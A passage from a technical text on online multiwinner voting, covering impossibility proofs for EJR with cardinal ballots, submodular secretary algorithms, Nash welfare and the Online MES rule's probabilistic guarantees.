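With approval ballots, then, a moderate increase in group size makes EJR achievable online. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin asked whether something similar is possible with cardinal ballots. They start from the definition of EJR for scores, in which a group that is large enough for the candidates in a set T can claim the sum of the lowest scores that its members give them. They define three relaxations:

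- **A fraction of the value (β-EJR).** Some voter in the group must get at least 1/β of the claim.
- **Extra candidates (EJR-γ).** Some voter must reach the claim after up to γ more candidates of her choice join the committee.
- **Larger groups (EJR for δ-cohesive groups).** Some voter must get the full claim, but only if the group is δ times as large as EJR requires. This corresponds to α-EJR for approvals.

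No online rule satisfies β-EJR for any finite β, EJR-γ for any γ up to k − 1, or the version for larger groups for any δ up to k.

The proof for β-EJR uses k voters, k seats and 2k candidates. First come the candidates a₁ to aₖ, then b₁ to bₖ. For some small ε > 0, the scores are:

| | a₁ | a₂ | … | aₖ | each of b₁ to bₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 − ε | 0 | … | 0 | β/k |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 − ε | … | 0 | β/k |
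| … | | | | | |
| Voter k | 0 | 0 | … | 1 − ε | β/k |

With as many seats as voters, each voter can claim one seat on her own. When a₁ arrives, voter 1 can claim (1 − ε)/β, which is more than zero. If the rule rejects a₁ and voter 1 values none of the later candidates, she gets nothing and the guarantee fails. The rule must therefore hire a₁ and, by the same argument, a₂ through aₖ, which fills every seat.

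The b-candidates then arrive. All k voters together form a group large enough to claim k seats, and each of them gives every b-candidate β/k points, so their claim is k · β/k = β. β-EJR therefore requires that some voter get at least β/β = 1, but each voter has only 1 − ε. With ten seats and β = 100, for example, each voter has just under 1 point, while the b-candidates would have given each of them 100.

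Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin state that the result holds even if scores have an upper limit, but the limit in their proof grows with β. On a fixed scale of whole numbers from 0 to B, Greedy Budgeting satisfies β-EJR with β = kB, because every group with a positive claim has a member with at least 1 point and no claim exceeds kB. No online rule can guarantee a smaller β. The same ballots show this if each a-candidate gets 1 point from her supporter and each b-candidate gets B points from everyone. With approval ballots, B is 1, so the best β is k. Approval ballots therefore have the same shortfall in value as cardinal ones, only on a smaller scale. The two differ sharply in the guarantee for larger groups.

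### One voter with rising scores

The ballots that Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin use for their other two results leave gaps in the proofs. The γ extra candidates may include the candidate a voter is missing, and if δ is above 1, the whole electorate can no longer claim all k seats. Both results still hold, and both can be proved with a single voter whose scores double with every arrival.

For the version with larger groups, let k + 1 candidates arrive with scores 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^k$. Even with δ = k, the voter can claim the value of any one candidate, because she is the whole electorate. Each new score is 1 more than the sum of all earlier scores, so if the rule rejects a candidate and nobody of value follows, the voter gets less than she can claim. The rule must therefore hire the first k candidates, which leaves no seat for the last one. A smaller δ protects more groups, so the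 rule fails there too. With ten seats, even a factor of 10 is not enough for cardinal ballots, although 2.93 is enough for approval ballots.

For EJR-γ, the scores keep doubling through k + 1 blocks of k candidates each. The rule must hire at least one candidate from every block. If it hired none from the latest block, k − 1 extra candidates could supply all of that block's value except its lowest score, which exceeds the combined value of all earlier candidates. With k + 1 blocks and only k seats, the rule eventually fails.

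For a single voter, PJR and EJR for scores are the same requirement, so these impossibilities apply to PJR too. The impossibilities don't depend on conflict between voters. The difficulty is the same as in the secretary problem when the employer keeps meeting better applicants. With approval ballots, a single voter doesn't pose this difficulty, because the rule can select the first k candidates she approves.

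The doubling needs a wide scale, up to 1,024 points for ten seats. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rule can satisfy the version with δ = 10 for ten seats. Only the whole electorate is then large enough to claim a candidate, and it can claim only one. The rule hires a candidate if every voter scores her above that voter's total so far. Each such hire more than doubles every voter's total, so the rule makes at most four hires before some voter has 10 points, and the remaining seats can go to anyone. The impossibility for larger groups therefore requires scores that can grow with the number of seats.

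### What survives with scores

Greedy Budgeting still satisfies the weak form of JR for scores, in every order. Suppose a group is large enough for one seat and all its members give points to the same candidate, but none of them gives points to anyone on the committee. Voters pay only for candidates to whom they give points, so the group's members have never paid for anyone. They therefore still had at least 1 between them when their common candidate arrived, and the rule would have hired her, which contradicts the assumption. The PJR guarantee also holds if each positive score counts as an approval, although it then ignores how high the scores are.

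Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin also define a strong form of JR that takes the size of the scores into account. If a group is large enough for one seat, then for every candidate, some member must get at least the lowest score that anyone in the group gives that candidate. No online rule satisfies this. In the earlier example with two seats, one voter values only a and the other gives b 1 point and c 2 points. If the candidates arrive in the order a, b, c, the rule must hire a and then b, because later candidates might be worth nothing to these voters, and it has no seat left for c.

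### Must a rule take the first deserving candidate?

All these impossibility proofs assume that when a group has a claim and a suitable candidate arrives, the rule must hire her immediately, because nobody suitable may follow. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin limit this premise to rules that must satisfy the requirement "with certainty". In the example with two voters, rejecting p is a mistake only if neither of the later candidates whom voter 1 might like appears. Even if that is unlikely, a rule can risk rejecting p only if it is allowed to fail sometimes.

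As shown earlier, a guarantee that holds with certainty under random arrival must hold in every order, so the impossibility results apply there too. They do not apply to guarantees that hold with probability below 1.

Randomizing the selection is not enough by itself if an adversary still chooses the order. In *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions*, Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022) let an algorithm choose a probability for each candidate and judge it by the expected value each voter gets. To compare the algorithm's outcome with an alternative, they divide each voter's value under the alternative by her value under the algorithm's outcome, and average these ratios over all voters. A factor of 1, the best possible, means that no alternative has an average above 1.

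Hiring every candidate with the same probability k/m guarantees a factor of m/k, or 100 with 1,000 candidates and ten seats. With cardinal ballots, no online algorithm can guarantee a factor better than the order of m/k, even for a single voter. An algorithm can put a small probability on each candidate in a rising sequence, but it can't identify which candidate should get most of the probability.

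A reasonably accurate forecast of each voter's total score over all candidates helps much more. With it, Banerjee and colleagues achieve a factor of order log(m/k). On the hiring board, the forecast would be that each theoretician will give out 3 points in total. When c2 arrives with 1 point, 2 points would still be to come, which rules out the possibility that nothing of value follows.

For approval ballots and a single seat, the best factor is of order log n. Even perfect forecasts of how many candidates each voter will approve cannot improve it, because they don't show whether voters will approve the same ones.

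A random order also makes the premise less plausible, without any forecast. In another example with ten voters and ten seats, ten candidates have one supporter each, a different voter for each, and ten are favourites whom every voter supports. If all the candidates with one supporter come first, Greedy Budgeting hires them and fails EJR. In random order, a favourite usually arrives early. Once the voters have paid equal shares for that favourite, any voter who has not yet bought their own candidate has less than 1 left and cannot buy that candidate alone, so the rule hires only favourites from then on.

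Greedy Budgeting then satisfies EJR unless the first two arrivals both have a single supporter. If only the first one does, her supporter ends up with ten representatives, that candidate and nine favourites. The first two arrivals both have a single supporter with probability 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the rule satisfies EJR on this profile with probability about 76%. The probability that all ten favourites come last is only 1 in 184,756.

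## Approximating the best total score

No online rule can guarantee EJR, but we can design a rule to maximize a score that is high only if satisfaction is spread across the voters. The guarantee is then a competitive ratio, as it was for total approvals. The scores below give less credit for a voter's second representative than for her first.

### Scores with diminishing returns

A Thiele score, named after Thorvald Thiele, who proposed such rules in 1895, gives credit w(1) = 1 for a voter's first representative, w(2) for her second and so on, where the credits never increase. *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (2026) lists the three best-known cases:

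- The approval count credits every representative with 1.
- Proportional approval voting (PAV) credits the j-th representative with 1/j.
- The Chamberlin–Courant score credits only the first, so it counts the voters who have at least one representative.

Suppose there are twelve voters and three seats. Seven voters approve a₁, a₂ and a₃, four approve only b, and one approves only c. The last column of the table gives the Nash welfare, explained below.

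| Committee | Approvals | PAV | Chamberlin–Courant | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, a₃ | 21 | 12.8 | 7 | 9.7 |
| a₁, a₂, b | 18 | 14.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| a₁, b, c | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.3 |

The approval count gives the largest group every seat. Chamberlin–Courant gives a third of the seats to a single voter and loses nine of the 21 approvals. PAV lies in between and keeps 18 of the 21, or 86%. According to *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules* (2026), the approval count favours excellence, Chamberlin–Courant favours diversity, and PAV favours proportionality and satisfies even EJR+. The same paper notes that finding the best committee is NP-hard for every Thiele rule except the approval count, even when all ballots are known.

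For cardinal ballots, Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin use Nash welfare, which they define as

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(1+u_i(W)\bigr),$$

where $u_i(W)$ is again voter i's total score for the committee W. A point adds more if it goes to a voter who has few. On the hiring board, counting each field once, c4 and c6 give log 7, while c3 with either of them gives log 3 + log 4 = log 12, so the sum favours one hire from each field. With approval ballots, Nash welfare is itself a Thiele score up to a constant factor, with credits of 1, 0.58, 0.42 and so on, slightly more generous to later representatives than PAV.

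The 1 in the formula keeps the logarithm finite for a voter who gets nothing, but it also makes the result depend on the scale of the scores. If the board divided all its scores by ten, c4 and c6 would win, because 1 × 1.6 is more than 1.2 × 1.3. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin treat the formula as equivalent to maximizing the plain product of the voters' utilities, but the two can elect different committees, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which committee maximizes the plain product.

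### One hire from each segment

All these scores are monotone, meaning that an extra member never lowers them, and submodular. In symbols, if committee A is part of committee B and c is in neither, then

$$f(A\cup\{c\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(B\cup\{c\})-f(B).$$

For Thiele scores this follows from the falling credits, since a voter has at least as many representatives in B as in A. For Nash welfare, Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin calculate that adding c to a committee X raises voter i's term by

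$$\log\left(1+\frac{u_i(c)}{1+u_i(X)}\right).$$

The more voter i already gets from X, the smaller this is. Summing over all voters gives the inequality.

Submodular scores are harder to handle than simple totals because a candidate's value depends on who else has a seat. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and Zadimoghaddam split the stream of m candidates into k segments of about m/k each and made one hire per segment using the 1/e rule. In each segment, their method observes the first 1/e of the candidates, then hires the next one who would raise the current committee's score by at least as much as the best one observed. If nobody does, it hires the last candidate in the segment.

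Do and colleagues apply this rule to Thiele scores. With Nash welfare as the score, it becomes Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin's Online Nash rule. On the hiring board, the segments are c1 to c3 and c4 to c6, and the rule observes the first applicant in each. In the first segment, it then rejects c2 and hires c3, who ties with c1. In the second, it rejects c5 and hires c6, again because of a tie. The resulting committee is one of the two that satisfy EJR.

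The proof uses random arrival twice. First, each member of the best offline committee is equally likely to fall into any segment, so a segment contains at least one of them with probability at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$, which is above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. An adversary who chose the order could put them all in one segment, from which the rule can hire only one. Second, the order within each segment is uniformly random whatever happened in earlier segments, so the rule hires the candidate with the largest gain in the segment with probability at least about 1/e.

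Bateni and colleagues proved that the expected score is at least (1 − 1/e)/7, or about 0.09, of the best possible. Do and colleagues and Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin both quote this factor, but the rule does better than that. To see why, pick one member of the best committee at random from each segment that contains any. Every member of that committee then has the same chance of at least 1 − 1/e of being among those picked, and submodularity ensures that the picked members keep at least that fraction of the best score OPT on average. If ALG is the rule's expected score, adding them all to its final committee would raise the score by at least (1 − 1/e)·OPT − ALG on average. Each of them would have added at least as much when her own segment came up, since the committee was smaller then. The rule secures about 1/e of the largest gain in each segment, so

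$$\mathrm{ALG} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{e}\left[\left(1-\frac1e\right)\mathrm{OPT}-\mathrm{ALG}\right], \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \mathrm{ALG}\;\ge\;\frac{1-1/e}{1+e}\,\mathrm{OPT}\approx 0.17\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

This equals the factor that Feldman, Naor and Schwartz reached in 2011.

### From 0.09 to 0.63

The rule can hire only one person from each segment, so it loses good candidates when a segment contains several. *Submodular Secretary Problems* (Kesselheim and Tönnis, 2016) gives a rule without segments. It rejects the first m/e candidates. At each later arrival, it finds the best committee of k among everyone seen so far, including those it rejected, and hires the newcomer if she is on that committee and a seat is free.

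The proof builds the random order from the end. Suppose we know which i candidates come first and what the rule does after position i. Each of the i candidates is then equally likely to stand at position i. The best committee among them is worth at least a fraction i/m of OPT on average, because each member of the overall best committee has arrived with probability i/m. The newcomer therefore brings, on average, at least 1/i of what that whole committee would add to the later choices. If $F_i$ is the expected score of everyone the rule chooses from position i onward, ignoring the limit on seats, then

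$$F_i \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{m} + \left(1-\frac1i\right)F_{i+1}.$$

Working back from the last position to t + 1 gives OPT times the same sum as for the 1/e rule, so the factor is again 1/e when the rule observes m/e candidates. The rule then makes about k choices on average, and in a large committee few of them fail because the seats are already full. The loss is greater for small committees, but Kesselheim and Tönnis prove a factor of at least 0.31. If the rule uses a fast approximation instead of finding the best committee at each step, the factor is 0.238 for any number of seats and approaches 0.275 for large committees.

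*The Submodular Secretary Problem* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raised the factor to at least 1/e for every number of seats and to 1 − 1/e in the limit as the number of seats grows. For 2 to 21 seats, it uses essentially the same rule, with an observation phase of 38% to 42% and a more careful proof. The table compares the paper's guarantees with upper bounds no rule can exceed.

| Seats k | Guaranteed fraction of the best score | Upper limit for any rule |
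|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.382 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.373 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.587 | 0.632 |

The 0.09 factor thus rises at least fourfold, and about sevenfold for very large committees. This applies to PAV, Chamberlin–Courant and Nash welfare, because the proofs only require the score to be monotone and submodular. These factors are not guaranteed for the segment rule, so a board would have to change its rule to get them.

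For larger committees, Abdi and colleagues set a price and hire a candidate if she would raise the score by more than that. The price goes up with each hire and falls as time passes, so that the seats fill at a steady pace. Let F(t) be the expected score at time t, with arrival times between 0 and 1. Adding the whole best committee to the current one would bring the score to at least OPT, so its members' gains add up to at least OPT − F(t). Each of them is equally likely to arrive at any moment. Rejecting one of them loses at most the price, but each hire brings in at least the price, and at a steady pace these roughly balance. The score therefore grows at a rate of at least

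$$F'(t)\;\ge\;\mathrm{OPT}-F(t),$$

apart from small losses, which gives F(1) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·OPT. For committees of 22 to just under a million seats, the price rule is combined with a rule for hiring one outstanding candidate, and it needs only about one evaluation of the score per arrival. The rule for smaller committees has to compare all possible committees, which is easy for two seats but impractical for 20.

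The upper limit already holds for the Chamberlin–Courant score. Consider an election with two seats and many yes-or-no questions, where every combination of answers is equally common among voters. Each candidate stands for one answer to one question, and the half of the voters who give that answer approve her. Two candidates with opposite answers to the same question represent all voters, while two who stand for different questions represent three-quarters. If very few questions have candidates on both sides, the first of such a pair looks no different from the other candidates when she arrives, and the rule has almost certainly rejected her by the time her opposite appears. The rule therefore gets hardly more than 0.75 of the best score, even with unlimited computation.

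### Caps on the committee

A department may also want a high PAV score while capping the number of hires from each field. *The Submodular Secretary Problem Goes Linear* (Feldman and Zenklusen, 2015) shows how to turn any rule that guarantees a constant fraction of the best simple total under matroid caps into one that does the same for submodular scores. Singla points out that combining this result with his proof of the matroid secretary conjecture gives a constant factor for every matroid, even for scores that an extra member can lower.

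Applied to Huang's optimal 1/e rule, the conversion guarantees only 1/(16e), or about 0.023. Joyce (2026), in *A Refined Analysis for Matroid Secretary with Submodular Objectives*, improved this to 0.115 for monotone scores. Feldman and Zenklusen's own factor for nested caps had been 1/144, or about 0.007.

Joyce's rule first rejects a random sample of candidates and builds an imaginary committee from it, always adding the candidate who raises the score most and still fits the caps. Each later candidate gets a fixed weight equal to what she would have added to the score at the point where this procedure would have picked her. Because the weights don't depend on whom the rule hires, it can treat them as ordinary scores and apply the matroid rule by Chan, Lin and Wang.

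When the candidates are projects paid for from one budget, *Submodular Welfare Maximization with Budget Constraints in the Random-Order Model* (Klimm and Knaack, 2026) guarantees 1/14.85, or about 0.067, of the best score. The previous best factor was 1/54.4.

### What a fraction of the score is worth to voters

A fraction of a sum of logarithms is much less than it sounds. If a committee W gets a fraction α of the best Nash welfare, which the committee W* achieves, then

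$$\prod_i \bigl(1+u_i(W)\bigr) \;=\; \Bigl(\prod_i \bigl(1+u_i(W^*)\bigr)\Bigr)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the best committee gives each of ten voters 9 points, so the product on the right is 10¹⁰ before it is raised to the power α. With α = 0.09, the product on the left only has to be about 8, and a committee can reach that by giving one voter 7 points and the other nine nothing. Even a committee with 63% of the best Nash welfare could leave three of the ten voters with nothing. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin say that a guarantee for the product itself would probably need a different approach.

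A high fraction of the best score can also be easy to reach. Over all 720 orders in which the hiring board could see the applicants, the Online Nash rule averages 81% of the best Nash welfare, but two applicants drawn at random average 75%. In 264 of the orders (37%), the rule hires nobody the theoreticians want, although they make up half the board. Greedy Budgeting averages 82% and gives both fields a colleague in every order. The segments here have only three applicants, which gives the rule little information, but the Online Nash rule also tends to exclude more voters than the other rules in Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin's simulations with ratings of sushi and films.

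PAV elects committees that satisfy EJR, but a committee that comes close to the best PAV score may fail even JR. In the twelve-voter profile, the committee of a₁, a₂ and a₃ gets 89% of the best PAV score but leaves out the four supporters of b, who are enough voters to deserve a seat. The committee of a₁, b and c gets only 83% but satisfies EJR.

A score extremely close to the best does guarantee EJR. Suppose a group of at least ℓ · n/k voters agrees on ℓ candidates, but each of its members has fewer than ℓ representatives. Then at least one of their common candidates has no seat, and adding her would give each member at least 1/ℓ more, or n/k in total. The committee now has one member too many. If we removed each of the k + 1 members in turn, a voter with r representatives would lose 1/r in r of these cases, or 1 in total. The losses therefore add up to at most n, and the cheapest removal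 costs at most n/(k + 1). The swap raises the PAV score by at least

$$\frac{n}{k}-\frac{n}{k+1}=\frac{n}{k(k+1)}.$$

A committee whose PAV score is closer than this to the best therefore satisfies EJR. With ten seats, 99.7% of the best score is always enough. No online rule can guarantee the fraction needed for large committees. When each voter approves only one candidate, the PAV score equals the approval count, and every online rule loses a fraction of order 1/√k of the best count on some profiles.

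### When approval probabilities are known

A board with records of past votes may be able to estimate how often its members approve a candidate. Do and colleagues consider the case in which every voter approves each candidate with the same known probability p, independently of the other voters and candidates. This assumption is much stronger than random arrival, but it lets one calculate the policy with the highest expected score by working backwards from the last candidate, as Lindley did for the secretary problem.

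For the approval count, let V(i, s, a) be the best expected number of further approvals when candidate i has a approvals and s seats are already full. Write $\bar V(i,s)$ for its average over the possible values of a. While the rule has a choice,

$$V(i,s,a)=\max\bigl\{\,a+\bar V(i+1,\,s+1),\;\; \bar V(i+1,\,s)\,\bigr\}.$$

When there is one seat to fill, the rule hires a candidate if she has at least as many approvals as the expected number from leaving the seat open. Suppose there are three candidates, and two voters each approve each candidate independently with probability 1/2. The last candidate gets 1 approval on average, so the rule hires the second if at least one voter approves her. Rejecting the first candidate therefore yields 1.25 approvals on average, so she is hired only if both voters approve her. This policy gets 1.44 approvals on average, compared with 1.56 for an offline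 rule, which sees all three candidates before choosing.

For other Thiele scores, the calculation also has to keep track of the representatives that voters already have.

| Score | Information needed about the voters | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval count | none beyond the current approvals | order of n²km |
| Chamberlin–Courant | how many have no representative | order of n³km |
| PAV | how many representatives each voter has | exponential in n, with about m·kⁿ states |

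For PAV, the running time is polynomial if the number of voters is constant. With three seats and 100 candidates, five jurors give about 24,000 states, but 20 jurors give about 350 billion. When voters are interchangeable, as in this model, it is enough to count how many have zero, one, two or three representatives. For 20 jurors and three seats, there are only 1,771 combinations of these counts, so PAV is also manageable when the committee is small. Do and colleagues make a similar point about Thiele scores with a fixed number of different credits, such as a version of PAV that stops after the second representative.

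The hiring board does not fit the model, because members of the same field always agree. This does not matter for the approval count, as long as the board knows how likely a candidate is to get each number of approvals. Chamberlin–Courant and PAV scores also depend on which voters approve together. If the estimated probabilities are wrong, the policy calculated from them is not guaranteed to achieve any fraction of the best score.

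## Representation with a known probability

A committee can come close to the best PAV score and still leave a cohesive group without the seats it deserves, and no online rule satisfies EJR with certainty. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin therefore propose Online MES, a rule that satisfies EJR with at least a known probability, however many candidates there are. It combines the Method of Equal Shares with the replacement rule for several seats. Their proof covers only elections in which each voter supports at most one candidate, and a simpler rule always satisfies EJR in those elections.

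### How Online MES works

1. The rule observes the first m/e candidates, about 37%, and hires none of them.
2. It runs MES on their ballots to elect a reference committee of k. These candidates do not get a job. They only set the standard for later ones.
3. The rule also keeps a running committee, which starts as a copy of the reference committee. When a newcomer arrives, the rule runs MES on the k members of the running committee and the newcomer, which leaves exactly one of these k + 1 candidates without a place.
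4. If the newcomer wins a place, she replaces the member who lost hers. The rule hires her if that member belonged to the reference committee. Otherwise it rejects her, although she stays in the running committee.
5. As in Greedy Budgeting, the last arrivals fill any seats that are still empty.

As with the replacement rule, step 4 never hires more than k people.

In the order of the table, the hiring board observes c1 and c2, who form the reference committee. The rest of the process is short:

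| Newcomer | MES elects | Displaced | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | c1, c3 | c2, from the reference committee | hire |
| c4 | c3, c4 | c1, from the reference committee | hire |

Both seats are now full, and the committee of c3 and c4 satisfies EJR. In other orders the rule does less well. It always rejects c3 if she is one of the first two applicants, and every committee that satisfies EJR includes her. Counting all 720 orders gives the following comparison:

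| Rule | Satisfies EJR | Leaves one field with nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Online MES | 31% | 34% |
| Greedy Budgeting | 25% | 0% |
| Two applicants drawn at random | 13% | 47% |

Online MES finds the right pair somewhat more often than Greedy Budgeting, but it leaves half the board without a colleague in a third of the arrival orders. Six applicants are very few for a rule that learns from the first two.

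### Why the reference committee must be full

Step 3 requires a running committee with k members, but MES often elects fewer. Suppose c4 and c6 are the first two applicants. The applied mathematicians spend all their money on one of them, say c6, and the theoreticians want neither, so MES elects only c6. If c3 arrives next, MES elects both c6 and c3. Because c3 displaces nobody, the rule rejects c3, the best candidate the theoreticians will see. If the board fills the empty place with c4 before c3 arrives, c3 displaces c4 and gets the job.

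In their experiments, Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin fill empty places with the candidates who have the highest total scores. They correctly remark that the choice of method does not affect their theorem, but the theorem does need some method of filling the places, because MES alone can elect fewer than k candidates. For example, if each voter supports only one candidate, MES elects k candidates only when the voters split into k groups of exactly n/k.

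Empty places are also common in practice. Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024), in *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, ran MES on 1,274 participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. MES spent only 45% of the budget on average when no further method was used to spend the remainder.

### The guarantee

The theorem states that if each voter gives points to at most one candidate, Online MES satisfies EJR up to p candidates with probability at least

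$$\left(\frac1e\right)^{k-p}$$

as the number of candidates grows. For EJR itself, p is 0. The guarantee is then 13.5% with two seats, 5% with three, 0.7% with five and 0.005% with ten.

These are low probabilities, but they do not fall as more candidates apply. Picking two of 100 candidates at random for a two-seat board would select both offline winners with probability 1/4,950, and that probability would fall to 1/499,500 with 1,000 candidates.

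The proof treats each offline winner separately. An offline winner is a candidate whom MES would elect if it saw everyone. Suppose she arrives at position i, after the t observed candidates. The first step is to show that she wins a place when she competes with the running committee. Her supporters give points to nobody else, so they still have all their money. She could lose only if all k members of the running committee offered their own supporters more points for their money. But those members' prices also depend only on their own supporters, so the same k candidates would have beaten her in the full election, which contradicts her being an offline winner.

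The second step is to find the probability that the person she displaces comes from the observation phase. As in the proof for the replacement rule, this probability is t/(i − 1), so with t = m/e, each offline winner gets a job with probability about 1/e.

Finally, if the rule hires all k offline winners, its committee satisfies EJR. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin put the probability of this at (1/e)^k, multiplying a factor of 1/e for each winner. For EJR up to p candidates, they multiply over only k − p winners.

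### Are the hires independent?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if hiring one winner does not make the rule less likely to hire another. The proof does not show this, and it isn't obvious, since the winners compete for places in the same running committee. The two-seat case can be checked using arrival times.

Each candidate arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and the observation phase ends at time s. When each voter supports one candidate, MES with a fixed method for filling empty places always elects the top two candidates of a fixed ranking, which we assume has no ties. Suppose both winners arrive after s, one at time x and the other at a later time y.

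When the later winner arrives, the running committee consists of the earlier winner and g, the best of the other candidates so far. The later winner displaces g, so she is hired if and only if g arrived before time s. This has probability s/y, since g's arrival time is equally likely to be any time between 0 and y.

Now suppose that g arrived before s. Then g was already in the running committee when the earlier winner came at time x, and the second place belonged to the best of the other candidates who had arrived by then. The earlier winner displaced that candidate, whose arrival time is equally likely to be any time between 0 and x, regardless of exactly when g came. The earlier winner was therefore hired with probability s/x. *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive* (2026) uses the same property to analyse a related rule for k seats, where each candidate known to have arrived before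 a time x was in the observation phase with probability s/x, independently of the others.

Given the two arrival times, the rule hires both winners with probability s²/(xy). Averaging over all arrival times after s gives

$$\int_s^1\!\!\int_s^1 \frac{s^2}{xy}\,dx\,dy \;=\; \left(s\ln\frac1s\right)^2,$$

which is exactly the square of each winner's own probability. At s = 1/e it equals 1/e², so the two hires are independent in the limit. With 100 candidates, of whom the rule observes 36, the probability of hiring both is 13.8%, already close to the limit of 13.5%.

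The argument extends to any number k of seats. The last winner to arrive displaces the best of the other candidates, the winner before her displaces the second-best of those who had arrived by then, and so on. Each step contributes its own factor, so all k hires are independent in the limit.

Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin leave open whether a better analysis could improve their bound. A better analysis cannot improve the bound on the chance of hiring all k winners if the ranking has no ties, but it can improve the bound on the chance of missing at most p of them, because the rule may miss any p winners rather than a fixed set of p. If the hires are independent, the number of winners hired follows a binomial distribution. The table shows the case p = 1.

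| Seats k | All k winners hired | At most one missed, according to the proof | At most one missed, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 36.8% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 13.5% | 30.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.08% |

Ties can further raise a winner's chance of being hired. Suppose the voters form k equal groups, each supporting only its own candidate, so that all the other candidates tie at zero. If the rule keeps the earlier candidate in a tie, no unsupported newcomer displaces an observed candidate, so the rule hires every winner who arrives after the observation phase. Each winner then has a 63% chance of being hired rather than 37%, and with two seats the rule hires both winners in 40% of cases.

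### Where a simpler rule always succeeds

The assumption that each voter supports at most one candidate makes EJR easy to satisfy. This follows from the definitions alone.

If a group has a claim to more than zero points, some candidate c must get points from every member. The members support no one else, so only c adds to the claim. The group is large enough for at least one seat, so c has at least n/k supporters. If c is on the committee, each member receives the full score she gave c, which is at least the group's claim. A committee therefore satisfies EJR if it includes every candidate with at least n/k supporters.

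There are at most k such candidates. No voter supports two of them, so k + 1 candidates with n/k supporters each would need more than n voters.

An online rule can therefore accept every candidate who has at least n/k supporters and reject the others until it has to fill the remaining seats. This rule satisfies EJR in every order of arrival, with cardinal as well as approval ballots, and it doesn't need an observation phase or comparisons between candidates. Greedy Budgeting already does this in these elections, because a candidate's supporters have not spent any of their budgets on anyone else and can afford her exactly when there are at least n/k of them.

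Suppose 100 voters have five seats to fill, and groups of 40, 30, 20 and 10 voters each support a different candidate. A candidate needs 20 supporters to earn a seat, so EJR requires hiring three candidates. Greedy Budgeting always hires them. Online MES hires all three with a probability of about 1/e³, or 5%, if it breaks ties without regard to arrival. This is higher than the theorem's 0.7% for five seats because only three of the five offline winners matter for EJR.

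The theorem guarantees even less in these elections when p is 1 or more. The definition of EJR up to p candidates lets each group choose its own extra candidates, so a group whose members support a single candidate can meet its claim by adding that candidate. Every committee in these elections therefore satisfies EJR up to one candidate, even a committee chosen without looking at the ballots.

### When observation pays

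Online MES is more useful when voters agree but prefer some candidates to others. Suppose that all voters give the same scores, all different and above zero. The whole electorate is then entitled to the k best candidates, so only a committee of exactly those k satisfies EJR. MES ranks the candidates by score, so the independence argument still applies, and Online MES satisfies EJR with probability about (1/e)^k. Greedy Budgeting selects the first k arrivals. With two seats and 100 candidates, it satisfies EJR in one of every 4,950 arrival orders, compared with 13.8% of orders for Online MES.

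The theorem excludes this case, since every voter supports many candidates, but the proof's method covers it. What the method needs is a fixed ranking, so that whether one candidate beats another does not depend on who else has arrived. Single-candidate ballots and unanimous ballots both provide this. Most elections do not, as the following profile with four voters and two seats shows:

| | w | x | y | z |
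|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Voter 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each voter starts with a budget of 1/2, so a candidate needs two supporters who still have their full budget. If all candidates are present, voters 1 and 2 buy w. Voter 3 cannot afford x alone, so she and voter 4 buy y. The offline winners are w and y.

Now suppose x and z form the reference committee and y arrives before w. MES first elects x, because voters 2 and 3 get more points for their money from x than voters 3 and 4 do from y. This leaves voter 3 with no money, so y becomes unaffordable. The empty place goes to z, who has 5 points in total to y's 2. The rule rejects y, although she is an offline winner, because w has not yet arrived to take voter 2's money. If w arrives later, the mistake becomes visible, but y can no longer be elected.

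For general ballots, the proof therefore no longer gives each offline winner a 1/e chance of being hired, so there are no such chances to multiply. With scores, even hiring all the offline winners would not always satisfy EJR, because MES itself then satisfies EJR only up to one candidate, as Peters and colleagues showed. When voters support several candidates and disagree about them, nobody has yet proved a positive lower bound on the probability that Online MES satisfies EJR, even for two seats.

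### Allowing voters to overspend

The same construction works with other offline rules. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin also try it with BOS, a variant of MES with bounded overspending that Papasotiropoulos and colleagues designed to correct a weakness MES has with cardinal ballots.

The weakness appears in an election with 100 voters and one seat. Candidate A gets 100 points from each of 99 voters and 1 point from the last voter, while candidate B gets 2 points from everyone. Each voter has 1/100, so electing either candidate costs all the voters all their money. MES compares candidates by the highest price per point that any supporter pays, and elects the one for whom it is lowest. For A, this price is 1/100, which the last voter pays for a single point. For B, every voter pays 1/200 per point. MES therefore elects B, with 200 points in total, although A has 9,901.

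BOS also considers buying part of a candidate. If each voter pays in proportion to her points, the voters can afford 99.01% of A at a rate of 1/9,901 per point. BOS divides the rate by the share that the voters can afford, which makes partial purchases look more expensive. It then picks the candidate with the lowest result, which here is A by a wide margin. The committee gets the whole candidate, and supporters who cannot cover their part of the full price end up with nothing left.

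In exchange, BOS gives up EJR. For approval ballots, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues prove that in a cohesive group that deserves ℓ of k seats, some voter falls short of ℓ representatives by at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{k-\ell}{2\ell}\right\rceil.$$

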